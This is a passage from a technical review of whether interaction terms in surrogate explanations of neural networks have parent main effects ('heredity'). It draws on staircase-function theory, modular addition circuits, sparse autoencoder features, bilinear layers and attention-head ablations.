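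*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) identifies which functions a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs. The paper considers functions that depend on only a few of the inputs and assumes that the network sees each example once. For the network to learn such a function, it must be possible to order the function's terms so that each one introduces at most one new feature.

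Every function of main effects and pairs that satisfies weak heredity meets this condition, because one can list the main effects first. The reverse is not true. In

x1 + x1·x2 + x2·x3

the first term introduces x1, the second x2 and the third x3. But neither x2 nor x3 has a main effect, so weak heredity forbids x2·x3. By the formula above, the weight on x3 grows once the weight on x2 has grown, and it doesn't matter that x2 entered through an interaction.

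Each term accounts for a third of the variance. Dropping interactions to enforce heredity would give an R² of 0.67 under weak heredity and 0.33 under strong heredity. Adding the missing parents instead would keep R² at 1. A search that imitates training would treat a feature as important once it appears in any selected term, much as Hao and Zhang do, so it would then test x2·x3.

The condition is necessary but not quite sufficient. The function x1 + x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x4 satisfies both it and weak heredity, but swapping x1 with x2 and x3 with x4 leaves the function unchanged. In the limit that Abbe and colleagues study, each unit's weights on x1 and x2 therefore stay equal, as do its weights on x3 and x4. The network then gives x2·x3 the same coefficient as x1·x3, even though x2·x3 is not in the function. Abbe and colleagues proved that almost any other choice of coefficients avoids this problem.

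A function such as x1 + x1·x2 + x3·x4 fails the condition because x3·x4 introduces two features at once, but networks may still be able to learn it. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define a function's "leap" as the largest number of new features that any term introduces when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that training time for d inputs grows roughly as d raised to the power of the leap or of two, whichever is larger. A pure pairwise interaction has a leap of two, so its training time should grow roughly as d², as it does for a staircase. An isolated product of three features would take roughly d times as long.

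Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that ordinary training can learn the exclusive-or of two among d inputs from a number of examples proportional to d times a power of log d. For pairs, then, having a parent gives only a logarithmic advantage, as in the calculation above.

*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (July 2026) relates these conditions to a wider class of "hierarchical staircase functions", in which later terms can combine several earlier ones. So there is good theoretical reason to expect hierarchy among interactions of many features, but little reason to assume that a fully trained network has no pure pairwise interactions. The theory also assumes independent, balanced inputs, which are rare in real data.

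### Modular addition has no main effects

Modular addition, a standard test task in research on how networks compute, is a clear counterexample to heredity. The network receives two numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For p = 12 this is addition on a clock face, and for p = 2 it is exclusive-or.

The network computes a score for each possible answer c and chooses the highest. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers trained on this task in 2023. As Memana (2026) recounts in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, they found that the networks represent the numbers as rotations around a circle. The score for answer c, as *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes it, is a sum over several whole-number frequencies k of

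cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is largest when c is the correct answer. The table shows this score for the answer c = 0 when p = 3 and k = 1.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| a = 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| a = 2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

Every row and column averages zero, so neither number has a main effect. This holds for any prime p because, when a is fixed and b takes each value once, the angle takes p equally spaced values around the circle, and their cosines sum to zero.

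The argument holds for any function of the remainder of a + b, not only cosines. For a fixed a, the remainder takes every value exactly once as b varies, so the function has the same average for every a. If a network's score for an answer depends only on the remainder, that score therefore has no main effects when all inputs are equally likely. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses the set of functions of the remainder, with their averages set to zero, to measure how far a network's hidden features have come to depend only on the sum.

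As with exclusive-or, dropping the interaction would reduce a surrogate's R² from 1 to 0, and including the parents would add only two flat curves.

### Main effects in real solutions

Trained networks do not always compute the ideal score. In He, Wang and colleagues (2026), *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the network applies the same weights to both numbers and adds the results before the activation function. Each hidden unit settles on a single frequency. For their theory, He and colleagues use units that square their input, here the sum of a cosine that depends on a and another that depends on b. Squaring produces a product of the two cosines, which creates the interaction, and also the square of each cosine on its own. Summing over units with evenly spread phases gives, up to a common factor,

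1/2·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) + 1/4·cos(2πk(2a − c)/p) + 1/4·cos(2πk(2b − c)/p)

The last two terms are main effects, which together account for a third of the variance. The interaction therefore satisfies strong heredity, although its parents do not help solve the task. A surrogate with only these main effects would favour the answers 2a and 2b, which are correct only when a and b are equal. With p = 23, as in the experiments, a and b are equal in one of every 23 input pairs, so the surrogate would do no better than guessing.

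Separate weights for the two numbers can remove these main effects. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) analyses a network whose units have independent phases for a and b, and shows that each unit's expected contribution is proportional to the ideal cosine.

Another known solution, the "pizza" algorithm, multiplies the ideal cosine by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|. For large p, the main effects account for about 18 per cent of its variance. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* were much closer to the ideal solution than to the pizza algorithm. Even among networks that all give the correct answers, whether the interaction has parents can therefore depend on which solution the network learned.

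Other recent work suggests that the single-frequency pattern is common but not universal. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the pattern for a generalised version of modular addition, while Memana shows that a network with one hidden unit need not converge to a single frequency.

Modular addition is an artificial task, and its lack of main effects depends on the inputs being uniformly distributed. If b were usually 0, a alone would predict the answer well. But the poker network described earlier also came close to having no main effects, on a more familiar task.

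### AND-OR interactions in language models

Other research describes language models using two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction contributes to the output when all of its words are present, and an OR interaction contributes when at least one of its words is present. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses these interactions to compare how open models predict the next word. The researchers chose ten meaningful words from each prompt and measured the output for all 1,024 ways of masking them. In one example, "strong" and "spatial" together raised the score for "variation" by 0.87.

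Typically, 50 to 150 of about 2,000 possible interactions were enough to reproduce the outputs for a prompt. Interactions that two models shared were stronger on average and tended to involve fewer words. By the paper's measure, shared interactions accounted for about 61 to 77 per cent of the prediction among the more advanced models.

These findings support sparsity, and perhaps a preference for small interactions, but neither property implies heredity. Lou, Yan and colleagues report how many words the interactions involve but do not report whether the parents of each pair are also present.

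The method also tends to remove parents. It splits the output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimizes the total absolute size of the interactions (*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, 2026). For the OR of two words, the Möbius coefficients given earlier (1, 1 and −1) have a total absolute size of 3. A single OR interaction gives the same output with a total of 1, so the method chooses it and the main effects disappear.

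Applying heredity to this description by dropping interactions would therefore remove both AND pairs and OR pairs that are already easy to read. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) describes AND-OR interactions as a way to analyse networks and acknowledges that other representations are possible.

The recorded outputs could still provide a better test of heredity than those available so far. With all 1,024 outputs for ten words, researchers can calculate every main effect and all 45 pairwise interactions exactly, without a search that might favour interactions with parents. They could then count the pairs with two, one and no parents in both the Fourier and the Möbius basis, and compare these counts with those expected by chance.

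## Heredity when the features are learned representations

The examples so far used inputs that people had chosen and named, such as the time of day or a word in a review. Researchers also explain networks using internal features learned in training, such as hidden units, attention heads, or directions in a layer's activation space. The surrogate then predicts the network's output from the activity of these features.

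Heredity requires a feature to have a fixed identity, so that two analysts mean the same thing by its main effect. It also requires a fixed direction, because mixing two features can turn their interaction into main effects. If the surrogate uses product terms, the feature also needs a fixed zero point, because shifting it adds or removes linear terms. A learned feature may lack the obvious identity and direction that an input such as age has.

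### An interaction that a rotation removes

Suppose a layer has two activations, u and v, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and the network computes u·v. This is a pure interaction. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2

Squaring and subtracting gives a² − b² = 2uv, so

u·v = (a² − b²)/2

The product of u and v is now a curve in a plus a curve in b, with no interaction. The new features are also independent and normal, so neither pair of axes is statistically simpler. In u and v, enforcing heredity by dropping the interaction gives an R² of 0, while in a and b, a surrogate with only the two curves has an R² of 1. Enforcing heredity by adding the parents instead keeps R² at 1 with either pair of axes.

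Nelder's reply to Lindley, that such recodings may make no practical sense, doesn't help here, because nobody chose u and v.

### Bilinear layers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study a type of layer in which a suitable rotation always exists. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, so each output is a weighted sum of products:

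Σ Q_jk x_j x_k

The weights Q form a symmetric matrix, which has perpendicular eigenvectors v_i with eigenvalues λ_i. Measured along those eigenvectors, the same output is

Σ λ_i (v_i·x)²

This is a sum of curves. For u·v, the eigenvectors are the directions of a and b, with eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2.

One of Pearce and colleagues' examples comes close to this textbook case. In a six-layer language model trained on short stories, a learned feature becomes active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. Its inputs include features for negation and features for negative sentiment. Products of a negation feature and a sentiment feature have large weights, while the squares of individual features have negligible ones, so the circuit looks like AND. The matrix of these weights has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature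 alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, and the two effects cancel. An analyst can therefore describe the circuit as an interaction with almost no parents, or approximately as two curves. The two-curve version has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activity. Pearce and colleagues picked this circuit by hand, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

Rotating to the eigenvectors removes the interactions from only one output at a time. Suppose the layer above also computes u² − v², which is additive in u and v but becomes 2ab, a pure interaction, in the rotated axes. No rotation makes both outputs additive. An analyst who explains several outputs with one set of features will usually have to keep some interactions, and which outputs have them depends on the choice of axes.

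Whether a bilinear layer has linear terms depends on whether it includes biases. Without them, it has only products and squares, so no product has linear parents. With biases b and c, each hidden unit computes (w·x + b)(v·x + c), which expands to include linear terms, just as shifting the features' zero points introduces them. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because performance did not suffer, although biases helped on a toy task that required a threshold.

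### What fixes a feature's direction

A ReLU acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating the units would change what the network computes. But where the next layer only multiplies the activations by weights, rotating the activations and undoing the rotation in the weights leaves every output unchanged. The analyst then has to choose the axes by some criterion other than the network's outputs.

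| Feature | What fixes its direction |
|---|---|
| Hidden unit with a ReLU | The ReLU, which acts on each unit separately |
| Attention head | The architecture |
| Activation that only a weight matrix reads | Nothing |
| Eigenvector of a bilinear layer | The output the analyst wants to explain |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | The requirement that few features be active at once |
| Named concept | The labels that people supplied |

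A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder multiplies the activations by weights, adds a bias, and sets all but the largest positive results to zero. Its decoder gives each feature a direction and reconstructs the activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each weighted by its feature's activity. Training minimises the reconstruction error.

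Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, trained such autoencoders on GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each activation consists of 768 numbers, and the dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Because there are far more features than numbers, many combinations of features could reproduce the same activation, but the limit of 64 rules out most of them. It also rules out most rotations, because mixing an active feature with an inactive one produces two active features. If u is active and v is zero, for example, a and b both have magnitude |u|/√2.

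In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested how much the axes matter. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active autoencoder features at one layer and removed random subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They recorded a behaviour, such as the model's preference for the correct form of a verb, and measured how much of its variance single-feature effects did not explain. They then repeated the test after randomly rotating the same 16 contributions in a way that kept their sum the same. The table shows five of their 18 comparisons.

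| Model and task | Unexplained, autoencoder features | Unexplained, rotated features |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, subject–verb agreement | 2.2% | 12.0% |
| Mistral-7B, gendered pronouns | 2.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, comparing numbers | 6.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemma-3 4B, factual recall | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| Mistral-7B, comparing numbers | 6.5% | 6.6% |

The autoencoder features left less unexplained in all 18 comparisons, by margins ranging from almost nothing to a factor of five. This is probably because a nonlinear effect of a single feature counts as a main effect, while a rotation spreads that effect over products of several features. The amount of interaction to explain in a network therefore depends on the axes, and sparse autoencoders tend to produce axes with less of it.

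### Features that change with the dictionary

Sparsity determines a feature's direction only for a given dictionary. In an example from Koromilas and colleagues, a dictionary might have one feature for stars and one for coffee, and would then need an interaction between them to represent "Starbucks". A larger dictionary might have a feature for Starbucks itself, which turns the interaction into a main effect. Enforcing heredity by dropping interactions could therefore delete the concept from a surrogate built on the first dictionary but keep it in one built on the larger dictionary.

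Longer training can also change the features without much effect on the usual quality measures. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer, each for twice as long as the one before. Reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation between a feature's activity and its approximation by two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59. Two autoencoders that reconstruct the activations almost equally well can therefore imply quite different interactions.

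Some features may not have a single direction. Networks that learn modular addition represent a number as a position on a circle, which takes two coordinates, and any rotation of those coordinates describes the position equally well. A heredity rule should therefore treat the whole circle as one unit, with one main effect for the pair of coordinates.

### A zero with a meaning

An autoencoder feature has a natural zero, because its activity is zero when the encoder does not detect the feature. This weakens the argument from shifts, since a model can sensibly include the product z1·z2 of two such features without their linear terms, just as it can with the product of two doses.

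A feature value of zero is a less reliable sign of absence than a drug dose of zero. An encoder that keeps only the 64 largest values records zero for the feature ranked 65th, even if that feature is weakly present. Whether a feature counts as absent then depends on how many others are active and how many values the researcher chose to keep.

Centring the features does little harm here, although in ordinary regression it removes a meaningful zero. For example, a feature that is 1 on one token in 256 and 0 otherwise has a mean of about 0.004, so centring two such features adds linear terms to their product with coefficients of only about 0.004 in magnitude.

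### Conjunctions of rare features

Functional ANOVA gives main effects to a conjunction whatever the zero, because it averages over the other feature. But if the features are rare, those effects are tiny. Suppose z1 and z2 are independent, each is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, and the network computes z1·z2. Averaging over z2 gives q·z1, so each main effect has a variance of q³(1 − q). The interaction has a variance of q²(1 − q)². The share of the main effects is

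2q³(1 − q) / [2q³(1 − q) + q²(1 − q)²] = 2q/(1 + q)

The next table compares this with the same calculation for OR and exclusive-or.

| Share of variance from main effects | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 67% | 18% | 2% |
| OR | 67% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Exclusive-or | 0% | 78% | 98% |

Exclusive-or, the standard example of a pure interaction, is nearly a sum of its two features when both are rare, because they almost never occur together. AND is then close to a pure interaction, because neither feature alone changes the output and each usually occurs without the other.

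AND still formally satisfies strong heredity because its main effects are not exactly zero, but a screening step would miss it. At q = 0.01, each parent accounts for 0.99 per cent of the variance even if the conjunction is the only thing the network computes. That is just below the one per cent cut-off that removed the time curve from the bicycle surrogate. With 64 of 16,384 features active, the average q is 1/256, and at that q the two parents together account for 0.8 per cent.

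Analysts most need a shortlist of feature pairs when the dictionary is large, since 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs. Screening on main effects would shorten the list, but it would tend to discard conjunctions, the kind of interaction that a phrase or a compound name requires.

Sparsity gives a better shortlist of pairs to test. The 64 features active on one token form only 2,016 pairs, and the analyst can test all of them on that token by switching features off, which takes 2,081 runs of the rest of the network. Two independent features with q = 1/256 are active together on about one token in 65,000, so the analyst also has to search a large body of text to find rare pairs.

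Switching features off at random changes the weights too. If each active feature stays on half the time, as in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, q is effectively 0.5 and a conjunction's main effects account for 67 per cent of its variance. Screening then has a good chance of finding it. An analyst can therefore correctly report that the same conjunction has strong parents in an ablation experiment and hardly any in ordinary text.

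### Features that occur together

Features in text are rarely independent. Suppose two features are each active on 1 per cent of tokens, and when one is active, the other is also active with probability r. For features this rare, the best-fitting pair of curves, one per feature, accounts for about 2r/(1 + r) of the variance in whether both are active.

| Chance that one is active when the other is | Share of variance from main effects |
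|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 95% |

When two features often co-occur, each is a good sign that the other is present, so their conjunction has parent main effects. At 90 per cent co-occurrence, enforcing heredity would not exclude the pair, and a surrogate with only the two main-effect curves would already have an R² of 0.95.

That surrogate would still mislead anyone who wanted to edit the network. When one feature is active alone, the surrogate predicts an output of about 0.47, whereas the network gives 0. This occurs on only 0.2 per cent of tokens in ordinary text, so it barely affects fidelity, but it also occurs when someone switches on a single feature to steer the model.

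Steering seems to make interactions more important. In Ma and colleagues' main experiments, which removed features that were already active, single-feature effects left a median of 1.5 to 8.2 per cent of the variance unexplained, depending on the model and task. In another experiment, they added up to 16 steering directions at different layers of Llama-3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. Single-feature effects left 64 per cent of the variance unexplained, and adding pairs reduced this to 39 per cent. The results varied by subject, and for law adding pairs made the predictions worse, probably because 100 questions per subject gave too noisy a measure.

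The network's response is closer to additive when its features are changed less. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the unexplained share fell in eight of nine settings. The same happens in factorial experiments, where narrowing the range of the factors shrinks interactions faster than main effects.

### A dictionary with interaction terms

An ordinary autoencoder adds up its features' directions, so it has to represent Starbucks with a feature of its own or as a mere sum of stars and coffee. PolySAE, the method of Koromilas and colleagues, keeps the usual encoder and adds products of two and three features to the decoder:

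reconstruction = constant + linear terms + λ₂ · (pairs) + λ₃ · (triples)

Separate directions for 134 million pairs would be far too many to train, so all three kinds of term share one projection, which gives each feature i a vector u_i. Linear terms use the whole vector, while pairs and triples use only its beginning (for GPT-2 small, 768, 64 and 64 entries respectively). This gives simpler terms more capacity, which is hierarchical ordering rather than heredity.

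Across four language models and three types of autoencoder, the interaction terms raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of text classifiers that see a single feature by about 8 points on average. The gain ranged from 0.7 to 12.3 points, and the reconstruction error stayed about the same. A plausible explanation is that the interaction terms absorb variation due to context, which leaves the individual features cleaner.

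Koromilas and colleagues also compared the size of each feature pair's interaction weight with how often the two features occur together. The correlation was 0.06, so the weights do not simply reflect co-occurrence. A low correlation could also mean that many weights are noise, so the researchers asked a language model to rate how well 70,000 of the stronger interactions matched a meaning composed from the two features, and 12 per cent scored above 0.9. If those interactions are real, many may join features that seldom occur together, and such conjunctions produce the weakest main effects.

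The form of the decoder has a consequence for heredity that Koromilas and colleagues do not discuss. What follows is an inference from their formulas. Feature i contributes a linear term and, together with feature j, a joint term:

linear term: C₁u_i

joint term: 2λ₂C₂(u_i ∘ u_j)

C₁ and C₂ are matrices, and ∘ multiplies the first 64 entries of two lists entry by entry. If the joint term is nonzero, some entry is nonzero in both lists, so neither u_i nor u_j is zero. If the columns of C₁ are also linearly independent, C₁ cannot turn a nonzero list into zero, so both features have linear terms. The decoder then satisfies strong heredity for every pair.

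The condition on C₁ is necessary for this guarantee. If two of its columns were opposites, a feature with equal values in those two positions and zeros elsewhere would have no linear term but could still take part in interactions. In all four models the linear list is as long as the activation, so C₁ is square, and dependent columns would be a coincidence. The same reasoning limits the size of a joint term to a constant times the product of its parents' sizes, which resembles Cox's remark about large main effects. The constant can be large, so the limit may be loose.

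This form of heredity does not exclude any pairs of features. PolySAE includes the parents of every interaction by construction, so their presence in a trained PolySAE is not evidence that the language model's own interactions have parents. The decoder also reconstructs activations rather than outputs. Two features can combine additively in an activation and still interact in later layers, and Ma and colleagues measured such interactions with ordinary autoencoders.

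In a steering experiment on 27 compound concepts, Koromilas and colleagues added the linear directions of each concept's two parent features to GPT-2's activations. This moved the target word up the model's ranking in 230 of 324 cases. For example, adding the directions for Canada and oil led the model to name the Keystone XL pipeline. Because the experiment used no interaction terms, the result suggests that the parents carry some of the compound's effect, at least once the later layers have processed them.

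### Attention heads

A transformer's architecture fixes the identity of its attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text. Researchers can switch each head off, so a surrogate over heads is much like one over masked words. *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) notes that many methods for scoring a network's components assume that the components' effects are additive. It also notes that strong links between every pair in a group of three may come from one three-way effect or from three separate pairwise effects.

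Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about American history. They studied three groups of three layers, at the beginning, middle and end of the model, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they zeroed the outputs of random subsets of heads 5,000 times and recorded the accuracy on 120 questions. They then used the fitted surrogate to choose which heads to remove. On the remaining questions, models pruned this way were more accurate than those pruned with a surrogate that had no interactions.

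Interactions accounted for more of the surrogate's variance in the deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Part of the within-layer effect may arise because Butler and colleagues compensated for removed heads by scaling up the others in that layer. Removing one head therefore changes its neighbours' contributions even if the model combines them additively. But they did this at every depth, so the scaling does not readily explain the increase with depth.

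The paper reports hierarchy rates for words and image patches but none for attention heads. Other work gives reasons to doubt that screening heads one at a time is safe. In a well-studied GPT-2 small circuit that completes a sentence with the right person's name, some heads copy the name to the output, and backup heads take over if those heads stop working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing both groups together, eleven heads in all, lowered the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, from 2.57. The effects of removing the heads one at a time add up to only 0.67.

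Backup between heads resembles synthetic lethality between genes. If either of two heads is enough, an analyst who starts from the intact model finds an interaction between them but no parent main effects. Averaging over random subsets of the heads, as Butler and colleagues did, would reveal those main effects.

Even the sign of a head's effect can depend on other heads. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), one backup head in the same circuit had an effect of −0.36 in the intact model, hurting performance, and +0.24 once the name-copying heads were removed. Averaged equally over the two states, its effect is −0.06, a tenth the size of the 0.60 difference between them. A rule that drops interactions whose parents' effects look small could easily remove this one. The circuit also contains AND-like dependencies. One group of heads receives information from earlier heads, and in all 36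 pairings of a head from that group with one of those earlier heads, each was less effective when the other was absent.

### Additive models over named concepts

People can also fix the features in advance by training a network to predict named concepts and then making the final decision from the concept scores alone. Pearce and colleagues note that this usually requires labelled examples of each concept and is somewhat less accurate than letting the network learn its own features. But the last step can then be a GA2M over the concepts. An image model might have curves for "striped" and "horse-shaped" and a surface that raises the score for "zebra" when both are high.

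Heredity means the same thing in a model built on labelled concepts as in one with ordinary inputs, because the labels give each concept an identity and a direction. The meaning of a zero score still depends on the scale. If the scores are probabilities, zero means that the concept is absent. If they are log-odds, zero means that the network assigns equal probability to its presence and absence, and a product of two scores without linear terms makes little sense. Rare concepts cause the same trouble as rare autoencoder features. If one image in ten is striped and, independently, one in ten shows a horse shape, the main effects account for only 18 per cent of the variance of their conjunction.

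Additive models over concepts can also be surrogates for a network that never used those concepts. The surrogate's interactions then describe how the output varies with the concepts, while the network may combine quite different features internally. An interaction between two concepts could appear because neither matches a direction the network uses, as u·v did before the rotation.

### The missing test

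A search found no direct test of heredity on learned features. Such a test would repeat the count proposed earlier for masked words, using learned features instead of words.

Ma and colleagues collected the data that come closest to testing heredity. For each prompt they fitted a model with 16 main effects and all 120 pairs, which is enough to count how many interactions have parents with main effects, but they report only how much variance the pairs explain together. In such a count, many pairs could satisfy heredity by chance. If 12 of the 16 features had main effects, 55 per cent of random pairs would have two such parents and 95 per cent would have at least one. Choosing the most active features makes this problem worse, since they are the most likely to have main effects.

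The rotated features could serve as a control. If interactions had parents more often than chance in the autoencoder's axes but not in the rotated ones, heredity would be a property of the features the autoencoder found. If the rates were the same in both, heredity would more likely come from how the experiment weights the subsets. Repeating the count with the features at their natural frequencies would show how many parents remain outside the ablation experiment.

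The attention-head data are less suitable for testing heredity. A model with all the pairs among 96 heads has 4,657 coefficients, and 5,000 noisy accuracy measurements are too few to estimate that many reliably. ProxySPEX compensates by favouring interactions that build on smaller ones, so its results cannot show whether the heads' interactions actually do. Counting fairly how many do would require many more ablations or fewer heads.
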